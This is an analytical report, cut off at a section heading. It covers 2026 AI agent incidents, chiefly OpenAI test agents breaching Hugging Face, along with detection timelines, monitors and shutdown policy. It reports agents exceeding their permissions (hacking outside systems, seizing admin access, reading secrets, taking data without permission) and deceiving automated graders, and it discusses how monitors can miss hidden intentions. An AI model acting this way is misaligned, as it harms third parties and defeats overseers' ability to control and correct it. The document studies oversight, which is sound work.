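The Hugging Face attack is the best known of these incidents, but OpenAI found it faster than it found several smaller ones. Forlini counts 19 cases on the page where OpenAI publishes them, the earliest from January. Most happened in May or June, and the company took months to find or disclose them. After July, the Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI to search the records of millions of past runs for misconduct, which probably explains why so many June incidents came to light in August and September. Without the attack, some of them might still be undiscovered.

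Detection seems to have become faster since then. The October case took ten days at most, and OpenAI's monitors flagged the September internet breach within minutes. But part of this improvement could be an illusion, because a list from mid-October can include only those October incidents that were found within days. It would be fairer to wait until early 2027 and count how many of the autumn's incidents were found late.

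Some incidents may also have gone uncounted. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), the office of Democratic congressman Greg Casar complains that Anthropic did not answer when he asked how often its internal models had acted outside their limits in the past year. OpenAI also tells developers in *Misalignment monitoring* that monitoring misses some misconduct.

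### The signs before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case, and it began long after the first warning signs. On 12 May, OpenAI's agents started leaving messages for one another on an internal server, although the company had meant them to work separately. By 26 May, some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both behaviours around that time.

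A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity disabled the server. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

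Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July reached people who could have stopped the tests, so the failure was in their decisions. What the team saw in May seems not to have reached the right people. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were. They had to judge how serious the outage was without evidence that another part of the company had.

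The agents first extracted confidential information from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the intrusion lasted until 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July because agents were breaking into more of OpenAI's own research network. Nobody yet suspected a connection to the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. On 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

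OpenAI discovered the attack partly by luck. If the agents had stopped their activity after 13 July, OpenAI would have received no alert on 19 July and might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face's investigators worked it out.

Other sources support parts of this timeline. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, gave the same dates for the intrusion. Reuters' sources also said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and someone had alerted the FBI. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at the company's offices.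 The investigation covers 26 June to 13 July, which ends before OpenAI discovered the attack. The exact times of the July alert and of the response to it therefore come only from OpenAI.

### The timing condition in July

Agents downloaded Hugging Face's private source code at 00:50 UTC on 13 July. After that, turning the agents off could no longer keep the code private. The download can therefore serve as a stand-in for the point of no return, although the attack strictly had none because it was not a catastrophe. OpenAI had 44 hours and 12 minutes to stop the agents between the first theft of confidential information and this download.

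Detection took 199 hours and 25 minutes, from 04:38 on 11 July to 12:03 on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes later. Detection made up 97 per cent of the total of about 205 hours, which was more than four times the time available.

OpenAI could already stop its own tests in July, and its responders did so on the 19th. A faster switch would have made no difference to Hugging Face, because even stopping every agent the instant the alert arrived would have been 155 hours too late. If the same alert had come at the moment of the first theft, and staff had responded no faster than they did, they would have begun stopping the tests almost 39 hours before the agents took the source code.

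That figure is a little generous, because responders only started stopping the tests at 17:37. OpenAI had blocked all new runs of ExploitGym by 20 July. Even if stopping everything had taken until the end of that day, 36 hours after the alert, there would have been 8 hours to spare. Shutting down the whole family of models took longer. OpenAI believed it had done so by 23 July, then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. If every copy had mattered, the shutdown would have been incomplete until then, ten days after the alert.

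The result also depends on which act counts as the first dangerous one. If the clock starts on 8 July, when the agents regained access to the internet, OpenAI had about five days and needed almost twelve. If it starts on 26 May, a team saw what was happening almost immediately, but the information was slow to reach someone who understood it and could act on it. A company that wants to respond faster would need to improve both detection and how it passes on what it detects, and a better monitor would improve only detection.

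### Seeing the danger without holding the switch

Hugging Face noticed the attack long before OpenAI did. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) point out in a letter to OpenAI that Hugging Face had already detected, disrupted and begun to investigate the activity by the time the two companies connected. Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but it could not turn off the agents, which were running on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI could have turned them off but did not know there was a reason to.

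Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote afterwards that the sophistication of the attack had made the company suspect a frontier lab, as Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports. The company's investigators also came across the name of an OpenAI server. A standing arrangement for victims to ask every large AI developer to check its own systems at once might have saved several days. This would cost far less than monitoring every model, but it would work only when the victim notices the attack, which is much less likely if an AI is quietly copying itself onto poorly defended computers whose owners rarely check them.

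Governments have a similar problem. An official with the power to order a shutdown can't act on an incident that the company hasn't reported, so for that official, detection time lasts until the company reports it. In another incident, OpenAI's agents targeted a public wiki, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. If the employees are right, the company detected the incident quickly, but everyone else learned of it several weeks later.

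The agents themselves could also have given warning. In a letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026) summarises published investigations which found that about 1,200 agents coordinated through the improvised message board, some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and none alerted a human. OpenAI quotes some agents that recognised the hacking as unethical and refused to take part, and others that acted to stop the transfer of private data. They recorded their objections in their reasoning or posted them to other agents, and no person was reading either. If there had been a channel for reporting misconduct to staff, an agent that objected might have used it. Such a channel would be less useful against agents that all shared the same harmful aim, since none would have a reason to report the others.

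### The 30-minute rule

Before July, OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' chains of thought. They covered many of its training runs and most of the coding agents its staff used, but not the tests in which the attack took place. The company now requires such monitoring for every training run or test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

OpenAI requires staff to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, but only for the most severe alerts. For now, people have to do the pausing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Responders can also end the experiment.

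If the rule had been in force on 19 July, and the alert had counted as severe, responders would have had to pause the tests by about 12:33, or shortly after 13:00 if the alert had taken the full half hour that OpenAI allows for sending it. Either time was more than four hours before they acted. In the hours before they did, the agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems and created an administrator account for themselves, so the rule would have prevented real damage inside OpenAI. It would not have helped Hugging Face, whose data had already been gone for almost a week.

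The rule's effect on 27 June is harder to judge. The alert that day was correct, since agents were probing the network, so responders applying the rule strictly would have paused the test. But ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so a responder could easily conclude that they were doing what the test required, or the monitoring system could give the alert too low a priority for the rule to apply. To avoid this, someone has to list beforehand which computers the agents may attack, so that anything outside the list counts as a breach, however normal it looks.

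### Whether the new monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI makes a stronger claim about its monitors than about the rule. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring system it had by late August would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". If this is right, and the team had followed the new rule, the tests would have stopped by about 10 July and the attack would not have happened.

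The claim is OpenAI's own, and it comes from running its monitors over records of an attack it had already investigated. OpenAI also says that, for its review of past runs, it used what it had learned from the investigation to make the monitor better at recognising this type of behaviour. It doesn't say how much of that tuning went into the system it now uses. A monitor tuned to catch one attack will tend to do well when tested on that same attack, and it could do much worse on the next one.

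The false alarm rate is also uncertain. A monitor can catch almost anything if it raises the alarm often enough, but responders who are paged several times a night will start to assume that each alert is another mistake. The 30-minute rule would then either stop a lot of legitimate research or become a formality. Judging the claim would require knowing how many harmless runs the same monitor would have flagged in the same week.

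The agents in July were also unusually open in their chains of thought. OpenAI reports that they were highly explicit even about their attempts to deceive the automated graders. Other models may be less open. Fortune (2026) cites research, including work by Anthropic's scientists, showing that a chain of thought does not always accurately describe a model's goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told the magazine that the company was aware of the risk and had designed its training to discourage models from hiding their intentions. Senator Richard Blumenthal argues in a letter to OpenAI that changes at the company have made its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, harder to audit and more prone to deception (Blumenthal, 2026). If he is right, results from the July models are weak evidence of how well the monitors would work on Astra.

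Automated readers also fail. In another June incident that Forlini describes, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, after questioning in writing whether this was ethical. A second model, which was grading the task, did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the responses as correct. In the October case, the model that misbehaved was a grader. Grading answers is a different job from monitoring for misconduct, but both cases are a reason to be wary of leaving one AI to report on another without any human checks.

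Casar and another House Democrat, Doris Matsui, asked OpenAI for its logs in August. The company's reply, which Casar dates to 31 August and The Next Web to 2 September, described closer monitoring and work on automated shutdown but did not include the logs. Anthropic had made a similar claim to Casar, assuring him that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented its three breaches. In his letter to that company, Casar (2026) wrote that while it withheld the logs, this was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate". The same is true of OpenAI's claim. An outside group with access to the logs and the monitor could test it fairly quickly by running the monitor on an unlabeled mixture of the July records and ordinary ones.

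The September incident is better evidence, because the monitors flagged it while it was happening and nobody could have tuned them to it in advance. But even if the claim about July is correct, an alert on 9 or 10 July would have come nearly two weeks after the 27 June alert, which staff investigated without stopping the test. The July alert would have helped only because of the new rule about what to do after an alert.

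### How far these cases resemble an emergency

Most of these incidents happened during training or testing, and in some of them the company had deliberately removed safeguards to see what its models could do. OpenAI says the instructions and software it uses in its public products can make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems in the same hacking test. It also says its system for reviewing agents' actions would have flagged many of the dangerous steps taken in July. Similar behaviour in a public product would therefore probably be rarer, and the company might notice it sooner.

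This is only partly reassuring, because developers run their most capable models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was one of these. A model that causes an emergency may well do so in a research environment like the one where OpenAI had no chain-of-thought monitors running in July.

None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to get the answers to a test, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to evade human reviewers. An AI that did try to avoid detection could take much longer than nine days to find. On the other hand, an AI causing large-scale damage would give far more people a reason to look for it, and someone might find it within hours. Nine days is therefore a poor estimate of how long detection would take in a real emergency. Whether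 detection would come soon enough depends on how much of the harm the AI could do before anyone noticed.

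## Why a visible warning may not lead to a shutdown

When OpenAI's security tool raised an alert on 27 June 2026, staff investigated it and let the test continue. Faster detection would not have changed that decision. The argument's second premise also covers such cases, where people have the evidence in time but don't shut anything down.

People can fail to act at two points. The staff in charge of a misbehaving system may decide it isn't dangerous enough to shut down. Long before that, a company or government may see a weaker system do harm and still not prepare for a later emergency. Most writing on warning shots is about this earlier failure, because the writers want governments to restrict AI before an emergency begins.

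### What makes a warning effective

In August 2026, researchers who favour an immediate halt to frontier AI development proposed eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective action.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible, given what people know now |
| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent the catastrophe |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression |
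| Sudden | The harm comes over a short period, so that society experiences a single moment |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to make them re-examine their beliefs |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more |
| Response available | A worked-out policy exists, and well-placed people are ready to argue for it |

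If an event had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, and the chances were independent, it would meet all eight only 17 per cent of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because the conditions tend to occur together. For example, a disaster that kills many people in a day is likely to be visceral, sudden and unexpected.

The list is also stricter than some shutdowns require, because the researchers had in mind a warning that would lead governments to stop the race to superintelligence. An engineer deciding whether to end one research job needs to see the danger in time, know which system is causing it and have a procedure to follow, but she doesn't need a public backlash. A government that wants to close every large data center in the country needs much more of the list to be met, because it would be asking the public to accept serious disruption.

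### A pandemic that AI helped to cause

The researchers consider it plausible that an AI model could help someone create a dangerous pathogen, because AI has already increased the number of people who could do such work and developers' safeguards are imperfect. A resulting pandemic would be visceral, sudden and unexpected. For comparison, COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths.

An outbreak of a pathogen made with AI's help might not lead to a shutdown, because it would be hard to trace to AI. Investigators would have to work out where the pathogen came from and then whether its maker had used AI, and the pathogen itself might carry no trace of that. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began, and nobody has settled where the 1918 influenza started.

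If the maker had used a model on a company's servers, the company could search its records. But AI companies don't keep every conversation indefinitely, and they may keep a dangerous one only if a safety filter flagged it. A filter that failed to block the request may also have failed to flag it. The maker could also spread the work over several accounts and models so that no single conversation looked alarming, or avoid hosted models. A company that found the evidence might want to hide it.

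A backlash against AI is doubtful even if everyone accepts that it played a part in an outbreak. People have long expected AI to improve medicine, and doctors would probably be using it to fight the outbreak. Governments could conclude that they need more AI, for example to detect suspicious orders of synthetic DNA. The warning might also come too late to be useful, because a severe pandemic could absorb governments' attention while AI developers carried on at almost their usual speed.

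Shutting down a model that helped create a pathogen would do little to stop the outbreak, because the pathogen no longer depends on the model by the time people fall ill. A shutdown could prevent another attack, but only if the next attacker had no copy of the model. The company would have done better to act on a suspicious conversation months earlier.

### An attack on critical infrastructure

Attacks on power, water or fuel supplies are likely, since hackers have already carried them out without AI. In 2015 they cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies gasoline and jet fuel to the southeastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline, causing fuel shortages, and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. AI agents can now do much of this work. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an agent using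 its Claude Code had carried out most of a hacking operation by itself. Hackers have also used AI coding agents to steal private data from nine Mexican government agencies.

A cyberattack makes a strong impression if it disrupts daily life. The hackers who attacked Colonial Pipeline never touched the pipeline's control systems, but they caused queues for fuel and panic buying. The attacks on Ukraine's grid were technically more sophisticated but made little lasting impression outside the security profession.

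It is easier to tell whether AI was involved in a cyberattack than in a pandemic. In the Mexican case, the speed at which the attackers wrote code was a clear sign that they were using AI. An AI company may also catch attackers who use its models. But confirming that AI was involved can still take time, and when a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, investigators did not immediately confirm whether the attackers had used it.

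A cyberattack might not surprise anyone, because people have heard about them for years. Another would shock the public only if it did exceptional damage or revealed an ability people thought AI lacked. If attacks get slightly worse each month, there may be no single moment when the public decides that something has changed.

Backlash is the hardest condition to meet. After the 2025 operation, Anthropic defended releasing such models by arguing that defenders need the same abilities as attackers. The argument is reasonable, but companies can repeat it after every attack. If a hostile state was responsible, people might be angry at that state instead. The researchers think the case for more AI could eventually fail if attacks kept getting through, because people would stop believing that AI could protect them.

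A shutdown can help more during a cyberattack than in a pandemic. An agent that is still breaking into a power company depends on its model for each new step, so the company hosting the model can interrupt it without waiting for public opinion to change. If the attackers are running a copy of the model on their own machines, there is no hosting company that can interrupt the agent.

### What COVID suggests about governments

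Nate Soares, one of the two MIRI writers who doubt that a superintelligence would give any warning, also doubts that a warning from a weaker AI would help much. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) uses COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic showed everyone how much damage a virus could do, but governments still fell short of what managing a worse one would require. For example, they did surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater for new diseases or clean the air in public buildings.

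Soares considers two counter-arguments. The first is that he may have misunderstood what governments would need to do about AI, in which case their failure on pandemics might be weak evidence of how they would handle it. The second is that governments act more sensibly when people who favour sensible measures hold senior advisory posts. Soares has some sympathy for the second but doubts that such advisers would make much difference, and he wants more decisive tests of both.

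The counter-argument that responding to an AI warning requires less of governments than preparing for a pandemic is stronger for shutdowns than for AI policy in general. Pandemic preparation takes years of spending on many separate measures, whereas an order to turn off one company's system is a single decision about a limited number of buildings, and the company may be willing to cooperate.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would be fairly simple to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses deadlier or more infectious to study them. Few researchers do this work, its benefits have in their view been negligible, and experts could not rule out that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. Yet in August 2025 the research continued around the world largely without restriction, although the US government seemed inclined to stop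 funding it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the pandemic may even have made a ban harder by turning the issue into a political dispute.

Governments have sometimes responded more actively, even to accidents far smaller than COVID-19. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause lasted until December 2017 and did not cover other viruses or privately funded work.

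Governments did much more during the COVID-19 emergency itself. In March 2020 many of them closed schools, shops and borders despite the enormous disruption. A government willing to do that would probably be willing to close a data center. But the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency on 30 January, and most Western governments waited until March to impose these measures. If infections double every three days, a two-week delay multiplies them by about 25. An AI that copied itself at the same rate would be on about 25 times as many machines after two weeks of debate. COVID-19 therefore suggests that governments would order an emergency shutdown, but only after a delay.

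### How people get used to warnings

People also react less to an event when they have seen many like it. Police use of drones to drop tear gas caused regional outrage in 2018 and 2024, but no lasting response. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. The press generally covers such assaults as defence industry news. Each step is only slightly stranger than the last, so none has caused worldwide shock.

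If Anyone Builds It makes the same prediction for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that in about 2010, people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in laboratory tests, and most people paid little attention. They expect that a slightly more competent escape attempt will not be news either, and that people may still regard such attempts as an old story when one succeeds.

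Companies can also explain each incident away. If a terrorist used an AI to make a bioweapon, the AI's developer could blame the terrorist and ask for more freedom to build AI for defence. If the terrorist had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, the developer could argue that a smarter model would have detected the trick. Either explanation might be partly true, which makes it hard to dismiss. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence, even to themselves, so experts will never fully agree on what an incident means.

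But repeated incidents can make people more alert. OpenAI had let its test continue in June, but by September it was willing to pause the training of its most capable models over a limited breach. Its staff had learned from the attack in July what a minor breach could lead to.

### Why people need to know what to look for

A disaster may be too confusing to serve as a warning. The founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, imagines an AI that controls equipment in intensive care units. The AI concludes that it can minimise costs and suffering by letting patients die, and kills several thousand people. Hospitals discover the deaths one at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and one victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of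 those still following the story are arguing about end-of-life care.

The founder argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. ChatGPT was such a warning for her because she knew enough about linguistics to be astonished that a computer could hold a conversation, and she left her job to campaign. Most people didn't have the background to see it as a warning. She therefore thinks campaigners must explain the danger before a disaster, even though it is harder to get people's attention then.

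Even specialists can disagree about whether a warning sign they had discussed for years has appeared. According to one account, AI safety researchers used to regard deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, as a clear reason to stop. When an Anthropic experiment produced something like it, they argued about whether the result was what they had meant.

A company preparing for an emergency has an easier task than a campaigner, because it needs a few dozen engineers and executives to understand an alert rather than millions of voters, and it can train them and hold drills. But a nationwide shutdown would depend on officials who may never have thought about the problem.

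### How far evidence moves sceptics

People may understand the evidence and still disagree. In the forecasting study by Tetlock and colleagues, 22 people with opposing views worked together to find out what evidence would change their minds, a method called adversarial collaboration. Half were sceptical that AI would cause a catastrophe this century and half were worried that it would. The sceptics expected to raise their estimate of this risk from 0.1 to only 1.0 per cent if they saw evidence that AI could copy itself and keep running without human help.

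The sceptics expected to raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1.0 per cent on evidence of an ability that would make an AI very hard to shut down. That multiplies the odds by about ten, so they expected to take the evidence seriously. Someone who started at 10 per cent and found the evidence equally strong would end at about 53 per cent. The sceptics' final estimate was low mainly because they had started so low.

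A low estimate can still justify a shutdown. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is *p*, the catastrophe would cost *L*, and a shutdown that costs *C* would certainly prevent it. The shutdown is worth ordering if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

For a sceptic who sees a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, a shutdown to prevent it is worthwhile if the catastrophe would do more than 100 times as much harm as the shutdown. The sceptic could easily agree to stop one research job but refuse to close a country's data centers, because closing them would do much more harm.

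The sample was small, and people are not always good at predicting how they would react to something that hasn't happened. The participants were also estimating the risk from AI over a century. Someone who puts that risk at 1 per cent might still want to turn off a particular AI that was copying itself at that moment.

### What stopping costs a company

The people best placed to stop an AI system often work for the company that earns money from it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, the company he runs, has many times given up revenue or a large part of its lead over competitors to follow its mission. One example was its decision to hold back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and the company warned investors in its prospectus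 that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors.

Competition had already led Anthropic to weaken its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. In February 2026 it limited the promise to cases where it had a substantial lead over its rivals, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told the newsletter that Anthropic had hoped the promise would lead to legislation or a treaty, but that neither had followed. He also argued that Anthropic would lose its credibility on AI risk if it stopped training frontier models while others went ahead.

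Another reason, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate this type of policy, was that the promise had created pressure to understate models' abilities in internal risk assessments. Any rule that attaches a serious consequence to a finding could have this effect, because the people writing the assessment know that an alarming conclusion would hurt the company. OpenAI's 30-minute rule should create less of this pressure, since a mistaken pause interrupts one activity for a short time.

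### Sputnik and Iraq

Sputnik is a well-known example of a shock that led to a fast response. The Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957, and it harmed nobody. Within a year the United States had founded NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and passed a law to spend much more on science education. Officials understood immediately that a rocket that could put a satellite in orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean.

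Sputnik led the United States to speed up its rocket development rather than turn against rockets, because Americans feared falling behind the Soviet Union more than they feared the technology. A dramatic demonstration of AI by a rival country could have the same effect, and a government hurrying to catch up would be reluctant to shut down its own systems.

Governments can also respond forcefully to the wrong thing. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *If Anyone Builds It* that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials already wanted to do. They suggest that politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough of them were prepared. This supports including a ready response among the eight conditions.

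### The pauses of 2026

The AI companies' own pauses are closer to an emergency shutdown than anything governments did about rockets or viruses. On 18 August, 29 days after OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. Some of its training stopped for two weeks. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

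OpenAI moved faster in September, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models within days of the internet breach. It said it would resume only after adding safeguards, but experts who spoke to the Russian radio station Business FM doubted that it would give its competitors time to catch up. Training resumed on 1 October, less than two weeks after it stopped. About two months later, Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* still described it as unclear whether the pause was in force.

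OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra may be better evidence of restraint, because the company gave up a release planned for October without waiting for the model to harm the public. But withholding a product that nobody is using is easier than taking one away from paying customers.

OpenAI might even have gained from pausing its training. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position could use some of the chips freed by a training pause to serve its customers, but it would lose revenue immediately if it had to turn off the public service.

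Siddiqui also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement might be difficult. In an emergency, a company that waited for its competitors to agree would take longer to decide.

### The limits announced on 30 November

On 30 November 2026 both companies announced further limits. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that companies should slow down. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text, by at least six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because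 the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Smaller research projects are continuing while Anthropic delays pretraining its next AI model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic may extend the delay if the safety work is still inadequate in January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

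Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* explains that this is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The wait gives researchers time to study the new model, though two weeks may not be enough. OpenAI took at least 67 days to discover the unauthorised payment that one of its models made in June. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

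In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Altman and Brockman also argue that without shared standards, a company that slows down cannot know whether its competitors are doing the same.

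Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's delay either. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another thought a fake pause would be so outrageous that an employee would expose it. The Tech Trenches blogger notes that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic released new models ten days before its shares began trading. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company mentioned a delay in its prospectus and could face legal trouble if that were false.

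Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi finds no explanation of how Amodei would know this. Without one, employees who thought Anthropic should stop would have no definite criterion to cite. Thezvi adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given outside evaluators all the employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

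### Whether companies ignore warnings

Companies did respond to warnings in 2026, but often slowly and partially. OpenAI interrupted valuable research twice and gave up a planned release, and Anthropic delayed its next model even though no incident had forced it to. The pauses lasted weeks and mostly affected training, and the companies kept selling their existing models.

The pauses are also only indirect evidence of how companies would act in an emergency. OpenAI and Anthropic announced them after the incidents were over, so the companies could take days or weeks to decide. The decisions OpenAI's staff made while agents were still misbehaving are better evidence. Staff responded much faster in September than in June or July, but all of these decisions concerned research jobs that OpenAI could interrupt with little loss.

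No company has yet had to decide, while an AI was out of control, whether to turn off a model that millions of customers were using. Turning it off would hurt the business immediately, and executives might have only ambiguous evidence of the danger. Governments would find it even harder to order a nationwide shutdown, because they would need to persuade more people and would have less practice. The premise that a warning would not lead to a shutdown is therefore weak for a single research job but much stronger for the larger shutdowns that a serious loss of control might require. Four weeks of deliberation may do no harm if the dangerous system is still years away, but it could be far too long once an AI has begun to copy itself.

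## Who can order a shutdown, and how quickly

Shutting down an AI system takes both the technical means to stop it and the authority to order their use. An OpenAI engineer on call has both for a single research job, but in a larger emergency different people may hold them. A minister may have legal power over a company but no access to its machines. A technician who could cut the power to a data center would probably lose her job for doing so without permission. If one of them has to find and persuade the other, the shutdown takes longer.

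The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, ITPro reports. Kiteworks had expected 60 per cent. Frontier developers are probably better equipped, so for them the harder question is who can make them shut a system down.

### The order of June 2026

The US government has already taken AI models offline without a kill-switch law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls limit who may receive a technology, and they can apply to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as buyers abroad.

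Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the order was issued because officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users, so everyone lost access until later in June, when the department lifted the controls and Anthropic redeployed the models.

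This case was much easier to handle than a loss of control would be. Amazon's researchers had found a specific flaw, so nobody had to catch the model misbehaving. Anthropic also complied. Suspending users' access was enough because the worry was misuse, but it would not stop a rogue agent running on the company's own research machines.

### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the government a power designed for such emergencies. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It would apply to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would cover a company that operates such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

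Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the Act becoming law. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model or moving the work that depends on it to an earlier version. The bill does not require anyone to test the switch before an emergency, although the department's rules could.

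The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The Secretary could also act on warning signs before anyone is hurt, for example if a model interferes with an order to shut it down, hides its actions from a monitor or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. A system that pursues any goal its developer or operator did not intend also qualifies under the bill.

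Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The bill sets no time limit for consultation. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order.

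A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force in the meantime, so a dispute over whether it was justified would not delay the shutdown. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and no reply would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. For a company that only just met the revenue test, $20 million would be about 15 times its average daily revenue from the technology. But a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, and if the shutdown would cost it half of that, paying the fine would be cheaper than obeying. The department must also give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before it can impose the fine. In an emergency, the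 provision that lets the Attorney General ask a court to enforce the law may be more useful.

### When the government would find out

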